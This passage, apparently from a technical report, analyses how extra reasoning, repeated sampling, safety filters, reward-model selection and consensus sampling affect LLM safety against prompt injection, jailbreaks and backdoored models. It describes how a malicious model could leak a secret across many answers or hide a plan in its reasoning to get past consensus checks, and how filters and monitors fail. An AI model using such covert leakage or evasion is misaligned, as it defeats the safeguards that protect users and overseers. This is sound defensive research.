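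The results for final answers alone broadly agreed with OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest reasoning budget and about 75% at the largest, while its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning made almost no difference on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

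The results reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning itself, which an attacker could read if the model displayed it. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

Some of this decline follows from arithmetic. If each reasoning token has a small chance p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that L tokens reveal something is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which grows with L. At one chance in 10,000 per token, 1,000 tokens give a 10% chance and 16,000 tokens give an 80% chance. This measure also counts a model as failing if it mentions a planted instruction to reject it, even though the attacker gains nothing. Wu and colleagues accept that the decline matters little for planted instructions, but they consider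 it serious for secrets and for harmful requests, where the reasoning may contain exactly what the attacker wanted.

Hiding the reasoning removes only most of the problem, because some models now call outside tools while they reason. In a simulation with an open model, Phi-4-reasoning, the share of cases with an unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13% as the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. This evidence is preliminary because the model had no real tools and only wrote out the calls it would have made.

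By the same arithmetic, two safety samples of 4,000 reasoning tokens each give the model as many chances to make an unsafe tool call as one generation of 8,000. If the tools are live, the calls from both samples take effect before any filter compares the final answers, and discarding an answer doesn't undo the calls made along the way. An agent that draws two samples therefore needs to hold back its actions until the system has chosen between them.

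### Whether a model needs to be robust already

Longer reasoning also helped much less against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that attacks on an o1 model with vision still succeeded 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level OpenAI showed, compared with 46% for the same images originally. They propose that extra compute helps only when a model can still follow instructions on the altered input, and therefore helps most in models whose training already included similar attacks.

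They tested this on three related image-reading models with little, moderate and heavy training against attacks. They told each model to trust a written description over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. An attacker then adjusted the image step by step until the model gave the wrong answer. With the strongest alterations, repetition raised the number of steps from 6.2 to 7.4 for the least protected model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most protected one. The extra compute was spent on repeated prompt text, which is much cheaper than reasoning.

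A second test, which used step-by-step reasoning on 200 altered images, supports the hypothesis less strongly. Accuracy rose from 62% to 73% in the most protected model and from 38% to 44.5% in the least protected. McDonald and colleagues report that the first gain is statistically significant and the second is not, but the two differ by only nine images. Two much larger models without special protection gained half a point and five points, which fits the hypothesis better. Most of the models were small and all worked with images, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to text.

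If the hypothesis is right, reasoning tokens and training against attacks are complements, so buying more reasoning for a poorly protected model is a bad use of money. Such models are also the most likely to need a second safeguard.

### Results from 2026

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) hides the harmful request by splitting it into pieces that the model must combine to recognise what the user wants. When the prompt contained no surrounding text, GPT-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. More effort also helped when the pieces were placed inside longer documents, and it helped most when the model needed several steps to combine them.

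Raising reasoning effort from low to medium cut the share of unsafe responses by about two-thirds, from 28% to 9%. Raising it from medium to high cut the share by one more percentage point. Accuracy followed a similar pattern, with large gains at first and very small ones later. It is unclear whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would show the same pattern, since GPT-oss-120b is well behind both.

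These results also suggest that longer reasoning helps when the model must work something out, such as which part of a document is an instruction or what several harmless-looking pieces add up to. It does little when a request is plainly harmful or plainly ambiguous, because the model has nothing more to discover. Wani and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy, with high returns on problems in which each step depends on the last and low returns on those that mostly require recall. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studies how the decision to refuse or comply emerges during reasoning. If a model usually decides within its first few hundred tokens, the rest of its reasoning can improve the answer but will rarely change whether it refuses.

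### An equal-budget test

Comparing two generations with one is unfair because the two together cost twice as much. A fair test would compare one long generation with two shorter ones that cost the same in total. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effect of parallel sampling on robustness remained largely unexplored.

The equal budget fixes how long the shorter generations can be. In the notation of the earlier cost formula, where c is the cache discount factor and S the cost of scoring, a long generation with T_L reasoning tokens costs as much as two short ones that each use

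T_S = (T_L − A) / 2 − (c × p_in × I + S) / (2 × p_out)

Splitting the 9,000 reasoning tokens of the long-reasoning request on Opus 5.5 between two answers leaves about 4,230 tokens for each if a small model scores them. If Opus 5.5 scores them at five cents each, each answer gets only about 1,740. An expensive scorer can therefore more than halve the reasoning behind each answer. The two short generations can run at the same time and finish in about half the time of the long one.

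The long generation should go through the same safety filter as the short ones, because otherwise the test would credit sampling with improvements that come from the filter. Suppose 9% of generations are unsafe, and the filter misses one unsafe answer in five but never blocks a safe one. A system that generates one answer and abstains if the filter blocks it returns an unsafe answer on 1.8% of requests and no answer on 7.2%. If the system instead generates a second answer after a block, and the two generations fail independently, it returns an unsafe answer on 1.9% of requests and no answer on 0.5%.

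In this example, a second generation makes the system more likely to return an answer but slightly less safe, because the filter gets another chance to make a mistake. The extra generation is wasted when the system should refuse the request anyway, since returning nothing is as good as refusing. It may help when a user wants a summary of a legitimate document in which someone has planted an instruction, because returning nothing would leave the user without the summary. Only a method that gains information by comparing the answers could be safer than the filter.

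The test should also run every prompt many times, to find out whether failures repeat. If a prompt produces an unsafe answer with probability u, two independent answers to it are both unsafe with probability u². The average of u² over all prompts is the square of the mean failure rate plus the variance of u. With a mean of 9%, both answers are unsafe 0.8% of the time if every prompt is equally risky, but 9% of the time if a few prompts always fail and the rest never do. A test that sampled only one answer per prompt couldn't distinguish these cases.

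Three further details could change the result. The experimenters should match the number of tokens the models actually use, since an effort setting influences the length but doesn't fix it. They should include harmless requests, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything. Human or automated attackers should target the whole system, including the filter, because attacks designed for a single generation may not be the ones that defeat two.

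In experiments on accuracy, several generations without reasoning can outperform one with reasoning and cost less. Marie (2026) compared the two in *How to Reduce LLM Inference Cost and Improve Accuracy*. Qwen3.5 27B solved 73.7% of programming problems in one attempt, with or without reasoning. With two attempts without reasoning, at least one was correct on 81.0% of problems, and the pair still cost far less than the single attempt with reasoning. On instruction-following tests, eight attempts without reasoning reached 71.4% at roughly 40% of the cost of one attempt with reasoning, which reached 66.7%.

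Both results depend on a perfect check. Automatic tests can identify a working program, but a safety filter is rarely that reliable. When Marie used majority votes instead, 32 attempts without reasoning beat one attempt with reasoning on contest mathematics, but eight attempts fell well short on MMLU-Pro. A majority vote also needs at least three answers, so it can't be used with only two generations.

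On planted instructions, QwQ-32B's success rate rose by 40 points while its reasoning budget doubled a little more than seven times, or about 5.5 points per doubling if the gains were evenly spread. As a rough forecast, halving its reasoning would then raise its failure rate from 25% to about 30%. With a filter that recognises failures, two of these shorter generations would leave the user without a safe answer only when both failed. That would happen between 9% of the time, if failures are independent, and 30%, if the same prompts always fail. A single long generation fails 25% of the time, so two short ones would do better unless the same prompts fail very consistently.

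For plainly harmful requests, Wu and colleagues found that refusals hardly changed as reasoning length varied between 100 and 16,000 tokens. Shortening the reasoning would therefore not reduce safety on these requests, and a blocked answer would serve as a refusal. The cheapest good option would probably be one short generation with a filter, which costs less than either option in the equal-budget test.

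## Filtering and choosing among several answers

A filter on a single generation blocks some good answers and lets some unsafe ones through. Extra generations can reduce either problem, depending on how the system uses them. The system can generate another answer only when the filter blocks one, or generate several every time and return the one with the best safety score.

### Drawing again after a block

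Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, and the filter misses 5% of the unsafe answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the safe ones. With one generation per request, the system returns an unsafe answer 0.05% of the time and no answer 2.93% of the time. About two-thirds of the blocks are mistakes, because safe answers are much more common than unsafe ones.

If the system draws one more answer after each block, and failures are independent, the filter blocks both answers on only 0.09% of requests. The average request needs 1.03 generations, which adds about half a cent to the long-reasoning request priced earlier. As in the earlier example with a 9% unsafe rate, redrawing gives more users an answer but is slightly less safe, with unsafe answers rising from 0.0500% of requests to 0.0515%.

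An operator can trade some of that availability for safety by making the filter stricter. Suppose a stricter setting misses only 1% of unsafe answers but blocks 15% of safe ones. With one generation, about 16% of requests would get no answer, which is too many for most products. With one redraw, that falls to 2.5%, lower than with the original filter and no redraws, and unsafe answers fall to about 0.012% of requests. Each request takes 1.16 generations on average.

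This works only if wrong blocks are partly random, so that a second answer to the same question has a good chance of passing. Some filters react to the topic instead. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that a harm-scoring model from an earlier project, Safe-RLHF, marked 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe. They attribute this to trigger words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", which can appear even in a refusal. A redrawn answer would probably contain the same words. The replacement they trained wrongly flagged 22 of the 466 safe answers and missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones, so error rates of a few percent are achievable, at least on answers that resemble the training data.

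### Picking the safest of several

Best-of-N can use a scoring model that ranks the candidates purely by safety. If the scorer never makes a mistake, the system returns an unsafe answer only when all N candidates are unsafe. With a 1% unsafe rate and independent failures, two samples reduce unsafe answers from 1% to 0.01% of requests, but every request requires two full generations.

A small amount of scorer error makes choosing between two answers much less effective. One safe and one unsafe candidate appear together in 1.98% of requests. If the scorer prefers the unsafe one in 5% of those cases, unsafe answers make up 0.11% of the total instead of 0.01%. A single generation with the filter described above does better, at 0.05%, although it sometimes returns nothing. Below a certain level of scorer accuracy, an operator gains more from a better scorer than from a third or fourth sample.

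### When failures repeat

The hundredfold improvement also depends on failures being independent across samples. Suppose half of the unsafe answers come from prompts on which the model always fails, and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining prompts. Two samples then reduce unsafe answers from 1% to about 0.5%, even with a perfect scorer. Ten samples also leave about 0.5%, because more sampling never produces a safe answer to a prompt on which the model always fails. Failures that tend to occur together across samples or models are called correlated failures, and they make extra samples less helpful.

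Correlation affects redrawing after a block differently, because on a prompt that always fails, every redraw produces another unsafe answer with another 5% chance of passing the filter. The table shows the effect in the example.

| Procedure | Unsafe answers if failures are independent | Unsafe answers if half the failures repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One answer, no filter | 1% | 1% |
| One answer, filtered | 0.05% | 0.05% |
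| Filtered, one redraw after a block | 0.05% | 0.07% |
| Filtered, redraws until an answer passes | 0.05% | 0.53% |
| Best of two, perfect scorer | 0.01% | 0.50% |
| Best of two, scorer wrong on 5% of mixed pairs | 0.11% | 0.55% |

A system that keeps redrawing until an answer passes the filter is about ten times as dangerous as one that stops after the first blocked answer. This assumes that the filter's misses are independent across draws, and the increase would be smaller if the filter consistently caught the same kind of bad answer. Still, a cap of one or two redraws avoids the worst case and barely reduces availability.

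Software engineers met the same difficulty decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter compares the outputs, so that with three versions, any two that agree can outvote a faulty third. As Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recounts, the method stayed mostly within safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one. (Language models have now made programs cheap enough to write that people are trying it again.)

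The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 independently written versions of one program. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests. The results led Knight and Leveson to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. A follow-up, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reported that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Proponents of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed their work.

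Those results concern one program, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to it. But the 27 programmers had little in common besides the specification, whereas two samples from one language model share the prompt, weights and training, so the samples' failures probably overlap at least as much. Drawing the samples from different models might reduce the overlap, which is part of the appeal of methods that require agreement between models.

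Measurements on language models do show overlap. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. One of the filters they tried, Google's ShieldGemma, blocked 14.2% of answers. If every prompt had the same 14.2% chance of a block, ShieldGemma would essentially never block all 256 answers to any prompt, but it blocked all 256 on nine of the 714 prompts (1.26%). On about seven other prompts, some answers passed, but all of those were unsafe.

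With their main filter, Llama Guard 3, 9.1% of the single answers that passed were unsafe. After 256 draws, 1.6% of the answered prompts still had no safe candidate among those that passed. A perfect scorer could therefore have removed about four-fifths of the unsafe answers, compared with half in the example. The real figure is less favourable, partly because many more prompts would lack a safe candidate with only two or three draws. The safety labels also came from an automatic classifier, and mislabelling one unsafe answer in 256 is enough to make a prompt with no safe candidate appear to have one.

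Extra samples fixed many of the failures but made no difference to a minority of them, as happened when Lee and colleagues restarted failed mathematics and science problems.

When failures are fairly common, an operator can measure the size of that minority cheaply by collecting prompts that produced an unsafe answer and generating a second answer to each. Out of 1,000 such prompts, about ten would fail again if failures were independent at a 1% unsafe rate, compared with about 500 if half the failures repeat. At 19 cents a generation, the test costs $190 plus the cost of judging the answers.

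Rare failures are much harder to test. If one answer in 10,000 is unsafe and failures are independent, two samples will both be unsafe once in 100 million requests. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, an operator would need about 300 million requests with no joint failures, and the second generations alone would cost about $57 million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, written at NASA about aircraft-grade software, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak for engineers to treat it as an axiom. Claims that very small risks can be multiplied together when sampling more than once warrant the same skepticism.

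### Ten samples in the safe-RLHF experiment

Few studies directly test best-of-N for safety, and one of the more striking results provides little evidence about sampling because both models it compared used best-of-ten. Pandit and colleagues trained a model with their own safety method and compared it with a model trained by the older Safe-RLHF method. For each of 80 prompts, they drew ten answers from each model and selected that model's highest-scoring answer. The score was the answer's estimated usefulness minus a penalty for any estimated harm above a threshold. A human expert judged 76 of the 80 selected answers safe for the new model and 49 for the Safe-RLHF model.

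The experiment didn't test single answers on the same 80 prompts, so it can't show what the other nine samples contributed. A separate test in the paper used one answer per prompt, on different prompts. Human evaluators judged 93.6% of the new model's answers safe and 64.0% of the older model's. With ten samples, the figures were 95% and 61%. The gap between the models existed without extra sampling, and these results give no evidence that sampling improved either model. With only 80 prompts and one judge, the ten-sample experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

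Pandit and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this kind of selection. If at least one candidate has an acceptable harm score, a large enough penalty ensures that the selected answer's harm score exceeds the threshold by no more than a chosen margin. The guarantee covers only the score a model assigns, so the selected answer can still be unsafe if the model mistakenly scores it as safe. The guarantee also doesn't apply when every candidate's score exceeds the threshold.

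### Complete answers compared with step-by-step search

A system can score partial answers instead of complete ones and continue only those that look promising. In mathematics, this kind of search often produces better results with the same compute. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does so for safety.

Qiu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024, with the much smaller Llama Guard 3 1B as the scorer. In their attack, the attacker writes the first ten tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues for at most 32 tokens. Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. They compared best-of-N with two kinds of tree search, both of which extend several partial answers at once and use the scorer to decide which to keep. They measured compute in TFLOP, or trillions of arithmetic operations. At about 90 TFLOP, the attack succeeded about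 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

The searches did worse because they used so much of the compute budget on scoring. Best-of-N calls the scorer once per finished answer, while a tree search calls it for every continuation it considers. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the number of continuations in beam search from two to four, attack success fell from 78% to 56%, but compute rose from 122 to 320 TFLOP.

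The attack rates in this comparison are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that it used only 32 prompts and that the gap between the two searches is about three prompts. The order was the same on the full set of prompts, however, with attack success rates of 58% for best-of-N, 76% for beam search and 79% for Monte Carlo tree search.

SAFFRON-1, the paper's own method, reduces the compute needed for scoring by training a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single call. It brought attack success down to about 40% with 60 TFLOP, while the best of the other methods needed about 190. Widening the search kept lowering attack success, but slowly, from 83% when the search followed one partial answer at a time to 34% when it followed 64. Sixty-four independent attempts that each failed 83% of the time would almost never all fail, but the candidates in a search aren't independent. Here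 they were correlated partly because the attacker had written the same opening for all of them.

These results may not carry over to reasoning models, mainly because their answers are much longer. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 16 billion operations for each token it generates, so a 32-token answer takes about half a TFLOP, and the comparison's budget of 90 TFLOP is enough for dozens of candidates. A single 9,500-token generation on the same model would take about 150 TFLOP, which exceeds the whole budget.

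Longer generations could change the ranking in either direction. A scorer that checked the reasoning every 500 tokens would add little compute, and a search that abandoned a bad line of reasoning early could avoid thousands of tokens that best-of-N would generate to finish it. But a model may write about dangerous material in its reasoning while deciding to refuse, and a scorer trained on finished answers might discard those branches. The experiment also can't show whether an answer that starts safely stays safe for another thousand tokens.

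### Safety hacking

Many systems combine the two approaches but rank the answers for usefulness instead of safety. After filtering, a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, picks the best of what remains. On a harmful request, the answer it rates most useful may be an unsafe one that passed the filter. Wachi and colleagues call returning such an answer safety hacking.

Their main result concerns the highest-scoring answers of each kind. For any usefulness score t, let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The probability that the system returns an unsafe answer from N draws is then at least

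(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

This is the probability that no safe answer scores above t and at least one unsafe answer does. In the boundary case, t is the highest score any safe answer can reach, so a is zero. If b is 1%, the formula becomes 1 − 0.99^N. The probability that the system returns an unsafe answer is then at least 63% at N = 100 and 99% at N = 500.

A more accurate filter delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. If unsafe answers that pass the filter make up a share ε of all draws and always outrank the safe ones, about 1/ε draws are enough to make an unsafe result more likely than not. So the filter's average accuracy, which is what developers usually measure, isn't enough to determine whether a system with a large N is safe.

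The boundary case is extreme: 1% of all draws must be unsafe, pass the filter and outrank every possible safe answer. In the running example, only 0.05% of draws are unsafe and pass the filter. Even if all of those outranked every safe answer, the system would return an unsafe answer on 0.1% of requests at N = 2, 0.5% at N = 10 and 4.9% at N = 100. Ranking N answers can multiply the rate of unsafe answers that pass the filter by at most N. A buyer who can afford only two or three long-reasoning generations is therefore largely protected from safety hacking.

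Wachi and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in a simulation. Of the answers drawn, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe answers that passed were worth less on average, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on the safe ones, so a few received very high scores. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When the reward model's errors were the same size for both kinds of answer, that share fell to zero by 32 draws. Drawing many candidates was therefore harmful only because the reward model made larger errors on unsafe answers.

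The test on the 714 harmful prompts showed a much milder effect. When the Beaver reward model ranked the candidates, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. As N grew, fewer prompts had no safe candidate. The increase came from prompts where Beaver ranked an unsafe candidate above the safe ones. With ShieldGemma as the filter, the rise was smaller, from 12.1% to 14.8%, and its exact size is somewhat uncertain because the standard errors were about one percentage point.

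Wachi and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a newer one, Skywork, and kept the same candidates, filter and safety labels. This time, unsafe answers fell from 9.1% to 6.8% as N rose to 256. The reward model thus determined whether extra sampling made the system safer or more dangerous. An operator could test for this before deployment by checking whether safe or unsafe answers get the highest scores on a set of labelled examples.

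The direction of the effect is more informative than its size because all of these prompts were harmful, which makes the percentages far higher than an operator would see in ordinary traffic. The answers were also limited to 512 tokens and came from a model without long reasoning.

### Making the selection more cautious

The simplest remedy is to pick at random among the answers that pass the filter. The share of returned answers that are unsafe then equals the share among those that pass, however many candidates the system draws. But the extra samples only help avoid refusals and don't make the answers more useful.

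Wachi and colleagues propose a compromise called constrained pessimistic sampling. The system first limits the usefulness scores to a fixed range. It then subtracts a cutoff from each score, drops the answers below the cutoff, and picks randomly among the rest, favoring those with higher scores. The choice is nearly random when a setting called β is large and close to ordinary best-of-N when β is small. In the simulation, the share of unsafe answers stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N when β was 1, but reached 15% with 8,192 draws when β was 0.02.

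The method comes with a limit that doesn't depend on N. If κ is the unsafe share of the answers that pass the filter and R is the width of the permitted score range, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is at most

κ + √((R / β) × κ × (1 − κ))

In the running example, κ, the share that the filter let through, is 0.0515%. With the simulation's settings of R = 4 and β = 1, the limit is about 4.6%, roughly ninety times κ. Ranking can multiply the rate by at most N, and this simpler limit is tighter until N reaches about 90. The new guarantee therefore adds nothing for the small numbers of samples that reasoning models allow, although the method may perform much better in practice than its guarantee.

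Pessimistic sampling also can't detect the unsafe answers that passed the filter, and it weakens a good reward model as well as a bad one. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. It would be useful mainly when an operator draws many candidates and doesn't know how good the reward model is.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so a large error suggests that the answer is unfamiliar to the reward model. The system then lowers that answer's score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6%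 and fell only to 81.1%. The extra computation is small, about the same as running the reward model again on each answer.

Yu and colleagues tested mathematics and general reasoning, where the answers that the reward model overrated tended to be unusual. But unsafe answers can be typical. If the model usually complies with a particular harmful request, a refusal is unusual, so the same penalty could push the system towards complying. An operator could reduce that danger by training the network only on answers that people had judged safe, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

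## Accepting only answers that several models would give

Filters and safety scorers can catch only harms that are visible in the answer. Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues published in November 2025 and later revised, relies instead on agreement between models about how probable an answer is.

### One request, step by step

The operator chooses k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe, and sets a limit of R attempts. It doesn't need to know which models are the safe ones. Each request then goes through these steps:

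1. The algorithm picks one of the k models at random and draws a full answer from it.
2. All k models compute the probability that they would have produced exactly that answer.
3. The algorithm accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again with a new draw. After R rejections it abstains.

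Suppose that two of three models are safe and behave identically, while the third is malicious and gives only answers that the other two never would. The operator sets s to 2. When the draw comes from a safe model, the three probabilities are p, p and 0. The two smallest average p/2 and all three average 2p/3, so the algorithm accepts with probability 0.75. When the draw comes from the malicious model, the two smallest probabilities are both zero and the algorithm always rejects. Two-thirds of draws are safe and three-quarters of those pass, so half of all rounds end in an accepted answer. (For an answer of a few hundred words p is astronomically small, but only the ratio matters.)

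A lower s makes the test stricter. If s equals k, the ratio is always one, so the algorithm returns the first answer from a random model.

With two models and s = 1, consensus sampling has the same target output distribution as an earlier algorithm that Vyas, Kakade and Barak introduced in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). To stop models from reproducing copyrighted works, they trained two models on separate halves of the data, so that at most one had seen any given work, and kept only outputs to which both assigned a reasonable probability.

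### The guarantee and its proof

The probability that consensus sampling returns an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof is short. Let f(y) be the average probability that all k models assign to an answer y, and let g(y) be the average of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y) / f(y), so it returns y with probability

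f(y) × g(y) / f(y) = g(y)

A malicious model can raise f(y) by assigning y a high probability, but f(y) cancels. Over at most R rounds, the chance of returning y is at most R × g(y), so the chance of returning any unsafe answer is at most R times the sum of g over all unsafe answers. The guarantee follows because the average of the s smallest probabilities is no higher than the average from any s models, including the s safest.

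If the two safe models each have a one-in-a-million chance of giving an unsafe answer and R is 4, the combined system's risk is at most four in a million, even if the third model is always unsafe. Picking one of the three models at random would give an unsafe answer about 33% of the time. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody has written it down.

The guarantee is much weaker for ordinary failures. In a talk on the method, Adam Kalai put the chance of jailbreaking today's models (talking them out of their safety rules) at perhaps 5%. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a limit of ten times that is not very useful. The method also can't help when every model has the same weakness. Some jailbreaks work across many models, and in those cases even the safest s models have a high risk. A backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in a model, is easier to defend against because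 the attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

The guarantee also limits how much information a malicious model can leak. The model can only choose one of R safe samples or an abstention, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits when R is 4. A random 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so one answer can't convey it. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so a malicious model could in principle leak the whole number over 23 or more requests.

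### What a request costs

Let Z be the probability that a round ends in acceptance, which equals the sum of g(y) over all possible answers. The system reaches the second round with probability 1 − Z, the third with probability (1 − Z)², and so on up to round R. The expected number of generations is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + (1 − Z) + … + (1 − Z)^(R−1) = (1 − (1 − Z)^R) / Z

The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. In the three-model example, Z is 0.5. With R = 4, a request takes 1.875 generations on average and gets no answer 6.25% of the time.

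| Acceptance per round, Z | Generations, R = 4 | Abstention, R = 4 | Generations, R = 8 | Abstention, R = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.01% | 1.11 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 6.25% | 1.99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.44 | 66% | 5.70 | 43% |
| 0.01 | 3.94 | 96% | 7.73 | 92% |

Consensus sampling costs little more than a single generation plus scoring when the models agree well, but when they rarely agree, the operator pays for nearly R generations and usually gets no answer.

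In a more exact version of the proof, the expected number of generations also multiplies the limit on risk, because later rounds add risk only if the system reaches them. In the example, the risk is at most 1.875 times that of the safe models, rather than four times. Poor agreement therefore raises the bill and the limit on risk by the same factor.

Each round also needs k − 1 scoring passes, one for every model that didn't write the answer. Scoring costs less than generating because the text already exists, so the model can process it as prefill. The model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

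At the chip speeds Lee and colleagues measured for Qwen3-14B, generating the long-reasoning request priced earlier takes about 3.45 seconds, and reading its 11,500 tokens of prompt, reasoning and answer takes about 0.51 seconds. If three models of that size ran the algorithm with Z = 0.5 and R = 4, the average request would need about 8.4 seconds of chip time, or 2.4 times as much as one generation. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, each scoring pass would cost 4.6 cents if charged as fresh input, and the average request would cost about 54 cents instead of 20, or about 2.7 times as much. Both estimates assume that the models agree on half their draws, which is optimistic for outputs this long.

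### The image experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts using three sources, one of which was compromised. Simple mixing, which returns an image from a randomly chosen source, returned an unsafe image 33% of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images. It abstained on 37% of prompts when it had one attempt and on none when it had four.

The abstention rates roughly match the theory. The three-model example predicts 50% for one attempt and about 6% for four, and 30 prompts are few enough for chance to explain the difference. No unsafe images appeared in 30 tries, so the 95% interval for the true unsafe rate extends up to 12%. That is well below 33%, but 30 tries can't confirm a risk of one in a million. For risks that small, an operator has to rely on the proof and its assumption that s of the models are safe.

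The experiment shows that the method works when the safe sources often produce the same things. Long written answers may not meet that condition.

### Agreement shrinks as answers get longer

The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer. If two of three models are safe, the chance of abstention is at most (1 − overlap/2)^R, where the overlap is between the two safe models. With an overlap of 0.2, that limit is 66% at R = 4 and falls below 1% only at R = 44.

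Small differences in style can add up over a long text. If one model tends to use semicolons and another tends to use dashes, each sentence further lowers the probability that the second model assigns to the first one's text. Vyas and colleagues measured such differences one token at a time, using two language models with 350 million weights, trained by the same method on separate parts of the same collection of web text. The results imply that the two models overlap by roughly 80% to 85% at each token.

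Multiplying the 85% overlap from token to token understates the overlap for a whole answer, because a model that gives one token a lower probability may give the next a higher one, and the differences partly cancel. That calculation gives an overlap below one in a thousand after 43 tokens and about 10⁻³⁵ after 500. A more lenient measure from the same experiment, based on the geometric mean of the two probabilities, suggests about one in 500 million after 500 tokens, and even at that rate the algorithm would almost always abstain.

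Current models should do better for two reasons. First, the overlap improved with size. Two models with 125 million weights differed about twice as much per token as the larger pair, and today's models are far larger still. Second, good models adapt to the text so far. After half a page of semicolons, a model that usually writes dashes will probably predict another semicolon, so early differences don't necessarily keep accumulating. However, companies train their models on different data and in different styles, which probably makes the models differ more than splitting one dataset did.

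An operator can also relax the test. The paper on consensus sampling describes a slack setting L that multiplies the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at one. The system then abstains far less often, but the limit on risk also grows by a factor of 2^L.

Vyas and colleagues used a similarly loose test on an image model that had memorised two pictures. The test rejected an image only if the full model gave it more than 2⁵⁰⁰ times the probability that one of the two models trained on half the data did. It rejected 3.5% of images, and none of the 2,000 images the system then produced was a copy. The copied pictures had probability ratios so extreme that they formed a separate group, so even a loose threshold caught them.

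With that much slack, the guarantee is useful only if the harm is unlikely enough under a safe model. Vyas and colleagues estimated that a safe model would produce a particular picture with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the limit on exact copying is still minuscule after multiplying by about 2⁵⁰⁰. But a hidden card number would appear by chance with a probability of about 2⁻⁵³. With R = 4, a slack of 29 bits, enough to offset the lenient estimate for 500 tokens, leaves a risk limit of about one in four million. A slack of 50 bits raises the limit to one in two, and above 51 bits the limit exceeds one and so rules nothing out.

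### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models have a further problem, because the visible answer doesn't have a probability that the model can easily compute. The same answer can follow from many different lines of reasoning, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

With thousands of reasoning tokens, there are far too many terms for any computer to add up. Vyas and colleagues describe the same difficulty for image models that refine noise step by step, since many sequences of steps can end in the same picture. They add that language models avoid it because they output the whole sequence of tokens, which was true in 2023. Reasoning models hide most of the sequence and show only the end, so one can infer from this remark that the difficulty returns for them.

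One way round this is to treat the reasoning and the answer together as the output. Every model can compute the exact probability of that text, and any limit on the risk of the whole text also applies to the answer. But the text is 9,500 tokens long instead of 500, so at the lenient rate of decline its overlap would be about 2⁻⁵⁵⁰. Two models that agree completely on the answer would still fail the test because they reached it in different words.

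Alternatively, every model can score the answer given the reasoning of the model that wrote it. This takes little compute and raises the overlap, but it gives up most of the protection. If a malicious model's reasoning contains a plan to hide a number in the answer, the other models have that plan in their context when they score, and may assign the resulting answer a fairly high probability. The guarantee is then relative to safe models that have been given a malicious prompt.

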